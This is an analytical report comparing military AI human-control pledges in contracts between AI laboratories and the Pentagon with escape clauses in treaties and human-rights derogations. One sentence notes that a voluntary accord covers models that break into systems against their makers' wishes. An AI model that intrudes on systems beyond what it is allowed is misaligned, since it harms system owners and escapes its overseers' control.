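# Military AI pledges that keep humans in control only where current policy requires it, judged by the record of treaty escape clauses

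## Human-control pledges tied to current policy, and how to tell whether a pledge constrains

A human-control pledge is a promise that people, rather than software, will make certain decisions about the use of military force. Governments have made such promises to one another, mostly about nuclear weapons and about military artificial intelligence (AI) in general. More recently, pledges have appeared in contracts, because the US Department of Defense (which has called itself the Department of War since late 2025) now buys AI models from private laboratories, some of which want limits on how it uses them. Some pledges apply in every circumstance, but others apply only where existing law or policy already requires human control, and it is an open question whether these change anything.

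### The clause and the company's summary of it

The leading example is the agreement OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted the next day, quotes terms that let the Pentagon use the system for "all lawful purposes" but not to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from a person. Earlier, the post lists OpenAI's "red lines", one of which is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems."

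The red line is unconditional, but the contract sentence has a condition. It also includes the word "independently", which leaves room for a model that helps direct such a weapon under some degree of supervision. The condition matters more because, on its face, the sentence prohibits only what some law, regulation or Pentagon policy already prohibits. A promise like this, which applies only where a stated condition holds, is a conditional pledge.

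There are also two promisors here, which is easy to miss. The red line is OpenAI's promise to the public, whereas the contract sentence is the Pentagon's promise to OpenAI. Suppose the Pentagon decided next year that a certain class of drone no longer needed human control, and no statute or regulation stood in the way. The condition would then fail for those drones, the Pentagon could use the model to direct them, and it would have kept its word. The same use would cross OpenAI's red line. And OpenAI, which writes that it could terminate the contract if the government violates the terms, would have no violation to point to. (OpenAI rejects this reading, on the ground that the contract fixes the rules as they stood at signature.)

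The clause appears to restate existing rules by design, not through hasty drafting. The negotiation ran only from a Wednesday to a Friday, according to thezvi's newsletter post *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted this was too little time. But a person familiar with the deal told Axios that the restrictions reflect existing US law and Pentagon policy, and that the intention was not to invent new legal standards (*OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models*). Altman similarly said that the Pentagon agrees with OpenAI's principles and "reflects them in law and policy, and we put them into our agreement". When the two sides amended the agreement on 2 March, they published new wording on domestic surveillance, including the purchase of commercial data about Americans, but nothing comparable on weapons.

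News readers mostly saw the pledge without its condition. Fortune (2026) left out the condition when it reported OpenAI's statement that its technology would not direct autonomous weapons systems, though the same article raised legal doubts about surveillance. Six months later, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported instead that the drafting ultimately allows any use the government deems legal. The Intercept's summary fits the published text better.

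OpenAI's case rests on more than the clause. Its models run only in the cloud, it keeps control of its "safety stack" (the training and filters that make a model refuse or flag requests), and its own engineers with security clearances work alongside the users. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need "edge" deployment, meaning a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract does not provide for. These arrangements could limit the Pentagon whatever its policy, so they may well constrain it more than the clause does. Their effect is disputed. According to thezvi, Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, thinks the cloud restriction makes no difference because any use in autonomous weapons would run in the cloud anyway. These arrangements are also controls over a product, so the pledge has to be judged separately.

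### Unconditional, vague and policy-dependent pledges

Human-control pledges come in three kinds, according to what the promise depends on.

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, with no exceptions and no reference to either country's current doctrine. Because the pledge is unconditional, neither government can alter it by changing its own rules. It is narrow, however, covering the decision to use the weapons but not the warning and planning systems that feed that decision, and it is a political statement with no means of verification. Two months earlier, at a summit in Seoul on military AI, 60 of about 100 countries had adopted a non-binding text promising human control and involvement in actions concerning nuclear weapons employment. GZERO Media (2024) reported that China did not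 sign it.

A pledge may instead depend on a vague standard. The usual example is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and dozens of other states have endorsed. The Declaration is not legally binding. Endorsing states say they should ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate care" in developing and using military AI, but each state decides for itself what is appropriate, so it is hard to show that a state has broken its pledge.

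The word "appropriate" also caused trouble in the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic, which collapsed just before OpenAI signed. According to thezvi, the Pentagon offered to ensure "appropriate human oversight" and to keep the ability to override or disable the system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers regarded the phrase as an escape hatch. In thezvi's example, if the Pentagon judged an override inappropriate, perhaps out of a reasonable fear that an enemy might seize it, the promise would no longer require one.

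The OpenAI clause is the third kind, a pledge that depends on current policy. On any given day it can be more exact than a vague standard, because one can look up what the policy requires. But its requirements change whenever the policy does. If the policy drops a requirement, a critic can no longer say that ignoring it breaks the pledge, whereas under a vague standard a critic can argue for years that some use of force lacked "appropriate" oversight.

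### What the other laboratories agreed to

Google's agreement of April 2026 belongs with the vague standards. Under the wording reported by The Jerusalem Post, the parties agree that the system is not intended for autonomous weapons, including target selection, or domestic mass surveillance, and should not be used for them, without "appropriate human oversight and control". Other terms weaken this further. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Joins OpenAI, xAI for a Classified AI Deal with Pentagon* reported that the Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose", that Google must adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, and that Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, describing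 the result as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". It also reports that Google and OpenAI both say they share the red line against autonomous weapons. They may well share it, but their contracts differ. OpenAI kept control of its filters and Google did not, while Google's wording covers target selection and applies whether or not policy requires human control.

Anthropic's earlier contract, from 2025, seems to have been firmer than either. thezvi reports that it prohibited using autonomous weapons without a human in the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. If so, the Pentagon had already accepted an unconditional commercial pledge under the same secretary who later objected to it. But thezvi relied on public and private sources and had not seen the contract, so this evidence is limited.

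Very little is known about the remaining laboratories. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), eight companies had agreed by May 2026 to deploy on classified networks. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Only one of those contracts, OpenAI's, reflects a classified-network deployment. In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other companies.

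A more general agreement might have filled the gap. On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page set of voluntary commitments ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls inside each company, an internal team to test them, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The named risks are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that break into systems unintentionally. Neither that article nor the Reuters report *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) mentions any term on weapons or on human control over force. The Accord covers what models might do against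 their makers' wishes, while the military pledges concern what a customer might do on purpose, so only the individual contracts cover weapons.

### Ways out of a promise

Treaties have included provisions for leaving or suspending a promise for much longer than AI contracts have, and their vocabulary is useful. An escape clause is any provision that lets a party lawfully depart from its commitment. The main types differ in what a party has to do to use them.

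A derogation is a declared, temporary suspension of some treaty duties during an emergency. Human rights treaties allow it and usually require the government to notify the other parties. An exception excludes certain conduct from a duty, often without any announcement. An exception is self-judging when its wording lets the party relying on it decide whether its conditions are met, as with trade rules that permit a state to take whatever action "it considers necessary" for its security. A withdrawal clause sets out how a party may leave the treaty, typically after some months' notice and with a statement of reasons.

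A conditional pledge resembles an exception, but its duty lapses when the condition fails, without anyone having to invoke anything or give notice. A government that derogates or withdraws, by contrast, must do something visible to escape its duty, and the notice gives other governments a chance to object. The Pentagon could strip the OpenAI clause of its effect by revising a policy for reasons unrelated to OpenAI, perhaps without anyone involved thinking of the contract.

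### Constraint and compliance

A pledge constrains a party if the party acts differently from how it would have acted without the pledge. Compliance requires only that the party's conduct match its promise, whatever the reason. For example, a lifelong teetotaller who promises not to drink will comply, but would have abstained without the promise.

Compliance alone is therefore weak evidence that a pledge constrains. The United States had already declared in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the periodic statement of its nuclear policy, that it would keep a human "in the loop" on nuclear use. If it keeps the promise it made in the 2024 Biden-Xi statement, that is no evidence that the promise constrained it. China had declined the Seoul text only two months before the statement, so the statement may have changed at least what Beijing was willing to say. Outsiders cannot observe whether it changed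 Chinese practice. These cases suggest that making a pledge unconditional is not enough to make it constrain.

A pledge that keeps humans in control only where current policy requires it prohibits only uses that law, regulation or policy already prohibits. A government that is already following those rules therefore loses no option by signing. If it later permits more uses, the pledge permits them too, as long as the clause refers to the rules as amended from time to time. If the clause referred to the rules as they stood on a fixed date, the pledge would not loosen when the government loosened the rules.

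The clause can still have an effect, because a government does not always follow its own rules. A contract can add a penalty for breaking them (OpenAI could walk away) and put more people in a position to notice, which would give an officer tempted to ignore the policy one more reason not to. On this reading, though, the clause does not make the policy any harder to rewrite.

Real cases rarely show whether a pledge made a difference, because nobody sees how the promisor would have acted without it. An episode at Google shows how easily a pledge could be credited with restraint that had another cause. The Next Web reports that Google had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon prize contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, but withdrew in February 2026 after an internal ethics review. Officially, it cited a lack of "resourcing". If the review was the real reason, something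 did constrain Google, but it was not the human-control clause in its classified agreement, which came two months later and concerns the Pentagon's use of Google's models. The informative cases are those in which a promisor had a strong reason to do the forbidden thing and it is clear whether it held back, broke the promise or used the exit. Years in which nobody was tempted show compliance, but little about whether the pledge constrains.

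### Five questions to put to any pledge

Before such a case arises, one can examine how a pledge is structured. Five questions cover most of what matters, and they apply equally to a treaty, a government's own weapons policy and a company's contract.

1. *Who decides that the condition applies?* An outside judge can find against the promisor. A promisor that judges its own case seldom will. thezvi's reading of OpenAI's position is that it trusts the Pentagon to determine what counts as lawful use.

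2. *Who can change the condition?* The OpenAI clause refers to law, regulation and Pentagon policy, and these have different authors. Changing a statute takes Congress. The policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is the Pentagon's own document. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* objects that current law on autonomous weapons already has wide loopholes in practice, and adds that the Pentagon can change many of the existing rules at any time.

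3. *What does using the exit cost?* The price may be a notice period, a public explanation, retaliation by other parties or embarrassment. Some exits are free, and a free exit gives the promisor no reason to hesitate.

4. *Who can check?* With the OpenAI agreement outsiders have had trouble establishing even the text. The government released a document in which the Pentagon sought models with "minimal refusal rates". Its lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that this was the signed version and then took the confirmation back, and OpenAI says it had rejected the language. In the contract update for the classified deployment, the section under the same heading is blacked out.

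5. *Does any minimum stay fixed?* Human rights treaties have a non-derogable core, a set of duties (the ban on torture is one) that no emergency permits a state to suspend. Anthropic's reported rule of a human in the kill chain would have served as a minimum of this kind. In the published OpenAI clause, if law, regulation and policy all stopped requiring human control, no requirement of human control would remain.

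## Why treaties contain escape clauses, and what limits their use

Almost every trade agreement lets its members suspend some of their commitments, and most modern treaties of any kind include a withdrawal clause. These clauses make a treaty less binding, but political scientists mostly argue that without them, a government that cannot foresee the pressures it will face might refuse to sign, promise less, or sign and later abandon the treaty altogether.

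### Promising under uncertainty

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, turned this explanation into a formal model of two governments that set tariffs on each other's goods. They use "escape clause" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a right to suspend a concession without leaving the agreement. Each government values low prices for consumers, tariff revenue and the profits of its own firms, but the political weight of those firms changes unpredictably from one period to the next. A government knows how strong the pressure from firms is at home today, but not how strong it will be next year or how strong it is abroad. Both governments do better if both keep tariffs low than if both raise them, but each does best by raising its own while the other keeps its tariffs low.

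Without an escape clause, only the threat of retaliation keeps tariffs low. In the simplest model the retaliation never ends, so cooperation lasts only if both governments value the future enough to resist the largest temptation they will ever face, and one very bad year can end the agreement. An escape clause lets a government having a bad year raise its tariff, accept a penalty that its partner can see, and return to low tariffs in the next period. The partner tolerates this because it may need the clause later. Rosendorff and Milner prove that, given this uncertainty about bad years, some agreement with an escape clause leaves both sides at least as well off as an agreement without one.

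Escape clauses should also make agreements easier to reach. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out that governments bargain harder over terms they expect to last. Rosendorff and Milner answer that governments have less reason to do so if they can occasionally suspend those terms.

Rosendorff and Milner offer only illustrations as evidence for their model and leave a proper test to later work. One illustration concerns arms control treaties, which seldom let a party suspend its duties temporarily, though several allow withdrawal after notice. They suggest that leaders face fewer domestic surprises in this field, partly because the military often takes part in the negotiations. That may be right for missile treaties between two governments. But a government buying AI models in 2026 can fairly claim to be much less sure of what it will want in three years, so wanting some exit from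 a human-control pledge is not suspicious in itself.

States can also cope with an uncertain future by limiting how long a treaty lasts. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treated a fixed term as insurance, which states should choose more often when the future is uncertain and they dislike risk, and less often when a fixed term is burdensome. These predictions held up well on a random sample of agreements. In the sample behind Koremenos (2016), *The Continent of International Law*, over 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones have a finite duration. Koremenos (2019) argued that under common conditions the finite term is what makes the commitment credible, presumably because a promise to do something for ten years is easier to believe than a promise to do it forever. Unlike a condition tied to policy, a fixed term has an end date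 that both parties know when they sign.

It is harder to show that escape clauses lead governments to make larger promises. In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) observed that scholars had applied this idea mainly to world trade rules, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and, since 1995, the World Trade Organization (WTO), but had produced little evidence on it. They set out to supply some, and researchers now cite their study, among others, as evidence that deep agreements, which demand large changes from their members, tend to be more flexible than shallow ones. This pattern fits the theory but does not quite prove it, because the governments that asked for escape clauses may have been the ones that already wanted deep cooperation.

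### What an exit has to cost

In Rosendorff and Milner's model, how well an agreement works depends on *k*, the penalty for using its escape clause. *K* is the largest penalty a government would accept to stay in the agreement rather than abandon it for good. If *k* is below *K*, a government keeps its promise whenever it would gain less than *k* by breaking it. When it would gain more, it accepts the penalty, breaks the promise temporarily, and then returns to compliance. If *k* is above *K*, no government uses the clause, and the agreement collapses at the first severe shock. If *k* is close to zero, the agreement survives, but governments suspend it so often that it achieves little. Two governments that bargain over *k* in advance will choose a value between these extremes.

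A government that uses an escape clause needs no enforcer to punish it, but it must penalize itself visibly, and the international institution's job is to tell the other members whether it has done so. If it has not, they treat its action as cheating and retaliate. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, consider the related problem that each government has private information about the pressure it is under when the time comes to carry out the agreement. Outsiders then struggle to tell a real emergency from an excuse. A penalty for using the clause helps, since a government with only an excuse has less reason to accept it.

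Trade law gives some idea of how much the penalty for using an escape clause deters governments. GATT's general escape clause, Article XIX, entitled the exporting country to compensation or retaliation, and governments invoked it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Antidumping duties, which governments may impose when they find that foreign firms are selling below fair value, require no compensation, and governments had used them more than 2,000 times since 1970. In the Uruguay Round, which created the WTO, GATT's members tried to bring governments back to Article XIX by making it easier to use. They removed the right to retaliate for the first three years and banned voluntary export restraints, a popular way around the article. So a party with several ways out of a promise tends to choose the one with the smallest penalty, and judging the promise requires knowing the penalty for each,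 including those in other documents.

Contract law has a similar idea, efficient breach, which holds that a party may sometimes do better to break a contract and pay damages than to perform it. The damages serve the same function as *k*. But a party owes no damages if its duty has lapsed because a condition failed.

### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate how much the penalty for breaking a promise matters. Suppose a government repeatedly has something to gain by breaking a promise, and the gain is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. If the government would lose 60 in retaliation and reputation by openly violating the promise, it keeps the promise whenever the gain is below 60, which is 60% of the time.

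Now suppose the government can also use an exit in every case, and loses 20 when it does. It never violates openly, because it always loses less by using the exit. It keeps to the promised conduct only when the gain from departing is below 20, which happens in 20% of cases. Compliance is now legally perfect, since every departure is lawful, but the promise holds the government back only a third as often as before.

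Suppose instead that an outside body reviews each request and allows the exit in one case in ten, regardless of the size of the gain. In the other nine, the old threshold of 60 applies. The government then keeps its promise in 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56% of cases, only four percentage points less than without the exit. If the reviewers can pick out the tenth of cases with the largest gains, the exit doesn't reduce compliance at all, because the government would have broken its promise in those cases anyway.

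| Arrangement | Keeps the promise | Uses the exit | Violates openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Exit costing 20, open in every case | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Exit costing 20, in a random tenth of cases | 56% | 8% | 36% |
| Exit costing 20, in the tenth with the largest gains | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Promisor redefines the condition at a cost of 5 each time | 5% | 95% | 0% |

In the last row, the promisor defines the condition itself, so the cost of using the exit is the cost of rewriting the rule. If that cost is 5 each time, the promise holds in 5% of cases. If it is 20, the result is the same as for the exit that was always open. The figure returns to 60% only when rewriting the rule costs as much as open violation.

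This still overstates how much the promise restrains a government, because the government can rewrite its rule once and benefit in every later case. With the promise in force and no other exit, the government acts only when the gain exceeds 60. That happens 40% of the time and leaves an average of 20 after the penalty, or 8 per case. With the rule rewritten, it acts every time and gains 50 on average, so rewriting is worth 42 per case. Even if rewriting carries a penalty of 60, the same as an open violation, the government comes out ahead if it expects at least two more cases. To deter a government that expects ten, the penalty would have to exceed 420.

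The example exaggerates by assuming that a government always gains something by breaking its promise, when most governments usually have no wish to do what the promise forbids. Officials also follow rules out of habit and conviction as well as calculation. But the order of the rows does not depend on the particular numbers. An escape clause does little damage to a promise if outsiders limit its use, but it can remove nearly all of the promise's force if the government making the promise writes the terms. The force of a pledge tied to current policy therefore depends on how difficult it is, politically and administratively, to revise that policy.

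### What it costs to leave a treaty

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) describes withdrawal clauses as a lawful, public way for a state to end its obligations. The state can often withdraw just by giving notice, without anyone's consent, but it remains answerable for breaches it committed before the withdrawal took effect. It also loses its say in how the treaty develops and any benefits of membership.

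Helfer collects enough cases to make it doubtful that these clauses are boilerplate that states rarely invoke, as lawyers had mostly assumed. In many of the cases, the state later came back. The Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization, UNESCO (the UN's educational and cultural body) and the International Labour Organization in the 1950s and later rejoined. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO in the 1980s, withdrew its funding, and returned after each had changed in ways it wanted. Iceland left the whaling convention in 1992, helped found a rival organization, and rejoined in 2002. These governments used exit as a bargaining tool, which works only if other members notice the departure and mind it.

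The League of Nations is the standard example of an organization that was too easy to leave. In the decade before the Second World War, Germany, Italy, Japan and several other members withdrew, and so avoided even the mild sanctions the League had attempted. Those departures are part of the reason the UN Charter has no withdrawal clause.

Even a treaty whose members never leave may not be constraining them. They may have promised only what they meant to do anyway.

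### Good compliance with shallow promises

In the early 1990s a group of scholars, including Abram and Antonia Chayes, argued that states generally comply with treaties and that enforcement has little to do with it. They attributed most lapses to ambiguous wording, a lack of administrative capacity, or social and economic changes that governments don't control. They therefore recommended consultation, technical help and openness rather than punishment.

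Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states usually comply with treaties without much enforcement, but rejected the inference that enforcement is therefore unimportant. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the local orchestras. She counts equally few mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the under-rehearsed orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments likewise choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break.

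To control for difficulty, Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They use a model of tariff cuts, in which both sides start from tariffs of 100%, to show why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to support a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. States that cannot or will not punish one another are therefore left with small cuts, which they then observe.

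Their examples fit this fairly well. The SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union required significant cuts in launchers and bombers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50% to 70%, roughly what both sides were planning. Most of the reductions in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol, which required them. By contrast, the ambitious Washington naval treaty of the 1920s had a poor compliance record. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000 tons than the permitted 33,000, and Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by a fifth.

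A few arms treaties count against the argument of Downs and colleagues because they demanded large reductions with little provision for enforcement, notably the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles in Europe and the first START agreement on strategic weapons. Downs and colleagues reply that these treaties look deep only when compared with the plans of a Soviet political system that no longer existed. This answer is weaker for the intermediate-range treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. The researchers also concede that their measure of depth is crude, because nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty.

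That difficulty nearly disappears for a pledge tied to a policy the promisor already follows. Such a pledge requires no change in behavior on the day of signing, so even years of perfect compliance would be little evidence that it had constrained the promisor.

### Whether commitments constrain or only select

Most treaties lie somewhere between such a pledge and the naval treaty. Researchers have tried to measure how much of members' compliance is due to the commitment itself, and they disagree about the effect of Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The article forbids restrictions on payments for current transactions such as imports and interest. Members choose whether to accept it, and cannot withdraw their acceptance.

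Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argued that accepting Article VIII of the IMF's Articles of Agreement changes what governments do. A government that accepts it would damage its reputation with traders and investors, who can take their business elsewhere, by restricting payments later. Using records for 1967 to 1997 and controlling for economic conditions, she found that countries bound by Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than other countries. Compliance was still far from perfect. The Dominican Republic was bound throughout the period and restricted payments every year.

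von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, went back to the same data, which cover up to 133 countries. The raw contrast is striking: bound countries had restrictions in about 26% of yearly observations and the others in about 76%. But much of the change came before the commitment. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in roughly the last four years before signature. The IMF itself encouraged members to liberalize first and urged them to sign only once they had largely done so. Comparing signatories with non-signatories is therefore like testing a drug by comparing people who chose to take it with people who chose not to.

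Some of the reasons a government signs, such as its leaders' commitment to open markets, are not measured in the statistics. von Stein's method allows for these causes by estimating the decision to sign and the later behavior together. With this method, the effect of signing shrank to 13 points for countries in their first year without restrictions and almost vanished by the second. Selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the standard estimate, depending on the year. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because signing is hard enough to keep out governments that would not comply and so shows investors which kind of government they are dealing with.

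Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied to von Stein in the same issue of the journal. They argued that a treaty can screen and constrain at once, since a government that honestly meant to comply may still face a crisis it did not foresee, and will then try harder to avoid restrictions if it has given its word. They also found that one variable in von Stein's model predicts signature almost perfectly, which makes the method's estimates unreliable. When they kept her other modeling choices and removed only the allowance for selection, the estimate for the first year rose from 9.8 points to at most 13.7. Most of the gap between the two studies came from other decisions, such as how to control for the time since a country last had restrictions.

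They instead paired each country that signed with a similar one that did not, matching on recent record of restrictions and on measures of economic openness. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, depending on how they filled in missing data. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

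Neither side's evidence settles the dispute. Matching removes only the differences that someone has measured, which is the weakness von Stein set out to fix, and an interval that wide is compatible with a small effect. But even von Stein finds an effect in the first year, when a country is most likely to slip back. It seems that the commitment had some effect, mostly early on, and that a simple comparison of members with non-members greatly exaggerates it.

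Simmons lists three ways in which Article VIII makes it harder to reverse course: it sets a written standard that the IMF's Executive Board interprets, it requires members to consult regularly with the Fund's staff, and it gives banks, traders and other governments grounds to complain. Article VIII also has an escape clause, but the Board decides whether to approve a temporary restriction, much like the reviewers in the worked example. No outside body interprets a pledge tied to the promisor's own policy.

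The IMF's rule for members that have not accepted Article VIII is closer to such a pledge. They may keep the restrictions they had when they joined, so at first they do not have to change anything. But they need the Fund's approval to introduce new ones, so they cannot loosen their obligations simply by changing national policy.

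## Emergency derogations from human rights treaties

Most experience with derogations comes from two treaties: the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a UN treaty with 173 parties, and the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg enforces against members of the Council of Europe. Both limit derogations with safeguards that the OpenAI clause lacks: a condition written into the treaty, an outside reviewer, public notice and a set of rights that can never be suspended. If governments still escape their obligations easily under these treaties, there is little reason to expect a pledge without the safeguards to hold better.

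### What a government must do to derogate

British negotiators proposed the ICCPR's derogation clause in the late 1940s. They argued that war loosened a state's treaty obligations anyway, so a treaty without emergency rules would leave governments freer than one with them. According to Comstock (2026), in *Human rights treaty derogation and COVID-19*, the United States and the Netherlands preferred general limits on each right, while other delegations feared that governments at war would drop the whole treaty without telling anyone. Because governments had so often abused emergency powers, the negotiators also decided to require them to give reasons as well as notice.

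The result is Article 4 of the ICCPR. Article 15 of the European Convention, which its drafters based on an early version of Article 4, is nearly the same. A government has to satisfy five requirements:

1. There must be a war or other public emergency "threatening the life of the nation". Under the ICCPR the government must also have officially proclaimed it.
2. Each measure must go no further than the situation strictly requires.
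3. The measures must be consistent with the state's other duties under international law. The ICCPR adds that they may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion.
4. The government must notify the UN Secretary-General, or in Europe the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, of what it has done and why, and again when the measures end.
5. It may not touch the non-derogable core. In the European Convention this comprises the right to life (except for deaths from lawful acts of war) and the bans on torture, slavery and punishment without law. The ICCPR adds freedom of thought and religion, recognition as a person before the law, and a ban on imprisoning people for failing to fulfil a contract.

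The UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the ICCPR, interpreted Article 4 strictly in *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001). It said that a natural disaster or a violent mass demonstration will seldom justify derogating, because the treaty already lets governments restrict movement and assembly in ordinary times. Even after validly proclaiming an emergency, a government must justify each measure separately. The Committee also added to the protections that governments may not suspend even in an emergency. These additions include bans on hostage-taking and secret detention, the basic elements of a fair trial, and a detainee's right to have a court rule promptly on whether the detention is lawful. It included that last right because a ban on torture does little to protect a prisoner whom no judge can reach. The Committee cannot compel any government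 to accept this interpretation.

### How judges have policed the exit

The first test came from Ireland, which held Gerard Lawless, a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), in a military camp for about five months in 1957 without bringing him before a judge. In 1961 the European Court ruled that it, not the Irish government, had the final say on whether the conditions of Article 15 were met. It defined the emergency the article requires as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organized life of the community. The Court accepted that Ireland faced such an emergency, although the violence was at a low level, and ruled against Lawless.

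Greece was a much harder test of the claim to the final say. Army officers seized power in April 1967 and filed a derogation the next month. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which shared supervision of the Convention with the Court until 1998. The junta argued that no outside body could review how a revolutionary government kept itself in power. In 1969 the Commission rejected that argument and found that the emergency did not exist. The ruling denied the officers a lawful excuse but did not make them restore the rights. Greece left the Council of Europe within weeks, before the other members could suspend it, and returned only in 1974, after the junta had fallen.

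Since then the Court has mostly deferred to governments on whether an emergency exists. In *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978) it reasoned that national authorities are better placed than an international judge to decide, because they are in direct contact with the pressing needs of the moment. This latitude, called the margin of appreciation, also covers the choice of measures, but the Court reviews those more closely. It asks whether ordinary laws would have been enough, whether the measure was a genuine response to the crisis, what safeguards detainees had and how long the measure lasted.

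| Ruling | Emergency accepted | Measures upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Lawless v. Ireland, 1961 | Yes | Yes |
| Greek Case, 1969 | No | No |
| Ireland v. United Kingdom (detention powers), 1978 | Yes | Yes |
| Brannigan and McBride v. United Kingdom, 1993 | Yes | Yes |
| Aksoy v. Turkey, 1996 | Yes | No |
| A. and Others v. United Kingdom, 2009 | Yes | No |
| Mehmet Hasan Altan v. Turkey, 2018 | Yes | No |
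| Dareskizb v. Armenia, 2021 | No | Not considered |

In the two cases where the government lost on whether an emergency existed, it had described political opposition as a threat to the nation. Armenia, for example, had declared an emergency over post-election demonstrations in its capital. The deference in other cases is partly due to how they were argued. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), nobody disputed the existence of an emergency in the Northern Irish and south-east Turkish cases.

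Of these rulings, *Brannigan and McBride* gives the least support to the hope that escape clauses restrain governments. In November 1988 the Court had ruled that the United Kingdom broke the Convention by holding terrorism suspects for more than four days without taking them to a judge. Instead of shortening the detentions, the government filed a derogation on 23 December so that it could continue them. Police later held the two applicants for about six and a half days and a little over four days. The Court accepted this as within the government's margin of appreciation, citing safeguards such as access to a lawyer.

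The Court reached the opposite result on similar facts in *Aksoy*. Turkish forces held Zeki Aksoy for at least two weeks on suspicion of helping the armed Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK). The Court accepted that PKK violence had created an emergency in the south-east, but it did not accept holding him that long without bringing him before a judge and with so few safeguards. It also found that his captors had tortured him, and no derogation can excuse torture.

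### The Belmarsh detentions

The best-documented case of judges stopping a derogation began with a duty that the British government could not suspend. In *Chahal* (1996), the European Court ruled that a state may not deport anyone to a country where they face a real risk of torture, even someone it considers a danger to national security. British law allowed the government to detain foreigners only while deportation was under way. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government therefore could neither deport a group of foreign suspects nor hold them for long without a criminal charge. Parliament quickly gave the Home Secretary power to detain such people indefinitely, and the government derogated from the right to liberty. Many of the detainees went to Belmarsh prison in London.

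Nine detainees challenged the power to hold them, and in *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004) the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against the government by eight votes to one. Nearly all the judges accepted that there was an emergency. But the power applied only to foreigners, although British citizens also posed a threat. If the country could cope with British suspects at liberty, detaining foreign ones was not strictly required. The detainees were also free to leave the country, and one had gone to Morocco and another to France. This was hard to reconcile with the government's view that they were too dangerous to release.

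The judgment freed nobody, because British courts can declare a statute incompatible with the Convention but cannot strike it down. Four days later, the government replied that it was for Parliament to decide whether to change the law, according to Hansard (2004), the official record of Parliament. But Parliament had given the detention power an expiry date, subject to periodic renewal, so ministers would soon have had to ask for an extension of a power that the highest court had condemned. Instead, the Prevention of Terrorism Act of March 2005 replaced it with control orders, which imposed restrictions such as curfews and could apply to British citizens too. A case note, *A. v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2005), describes the Act as the end of a chain of events that the ruling set off.

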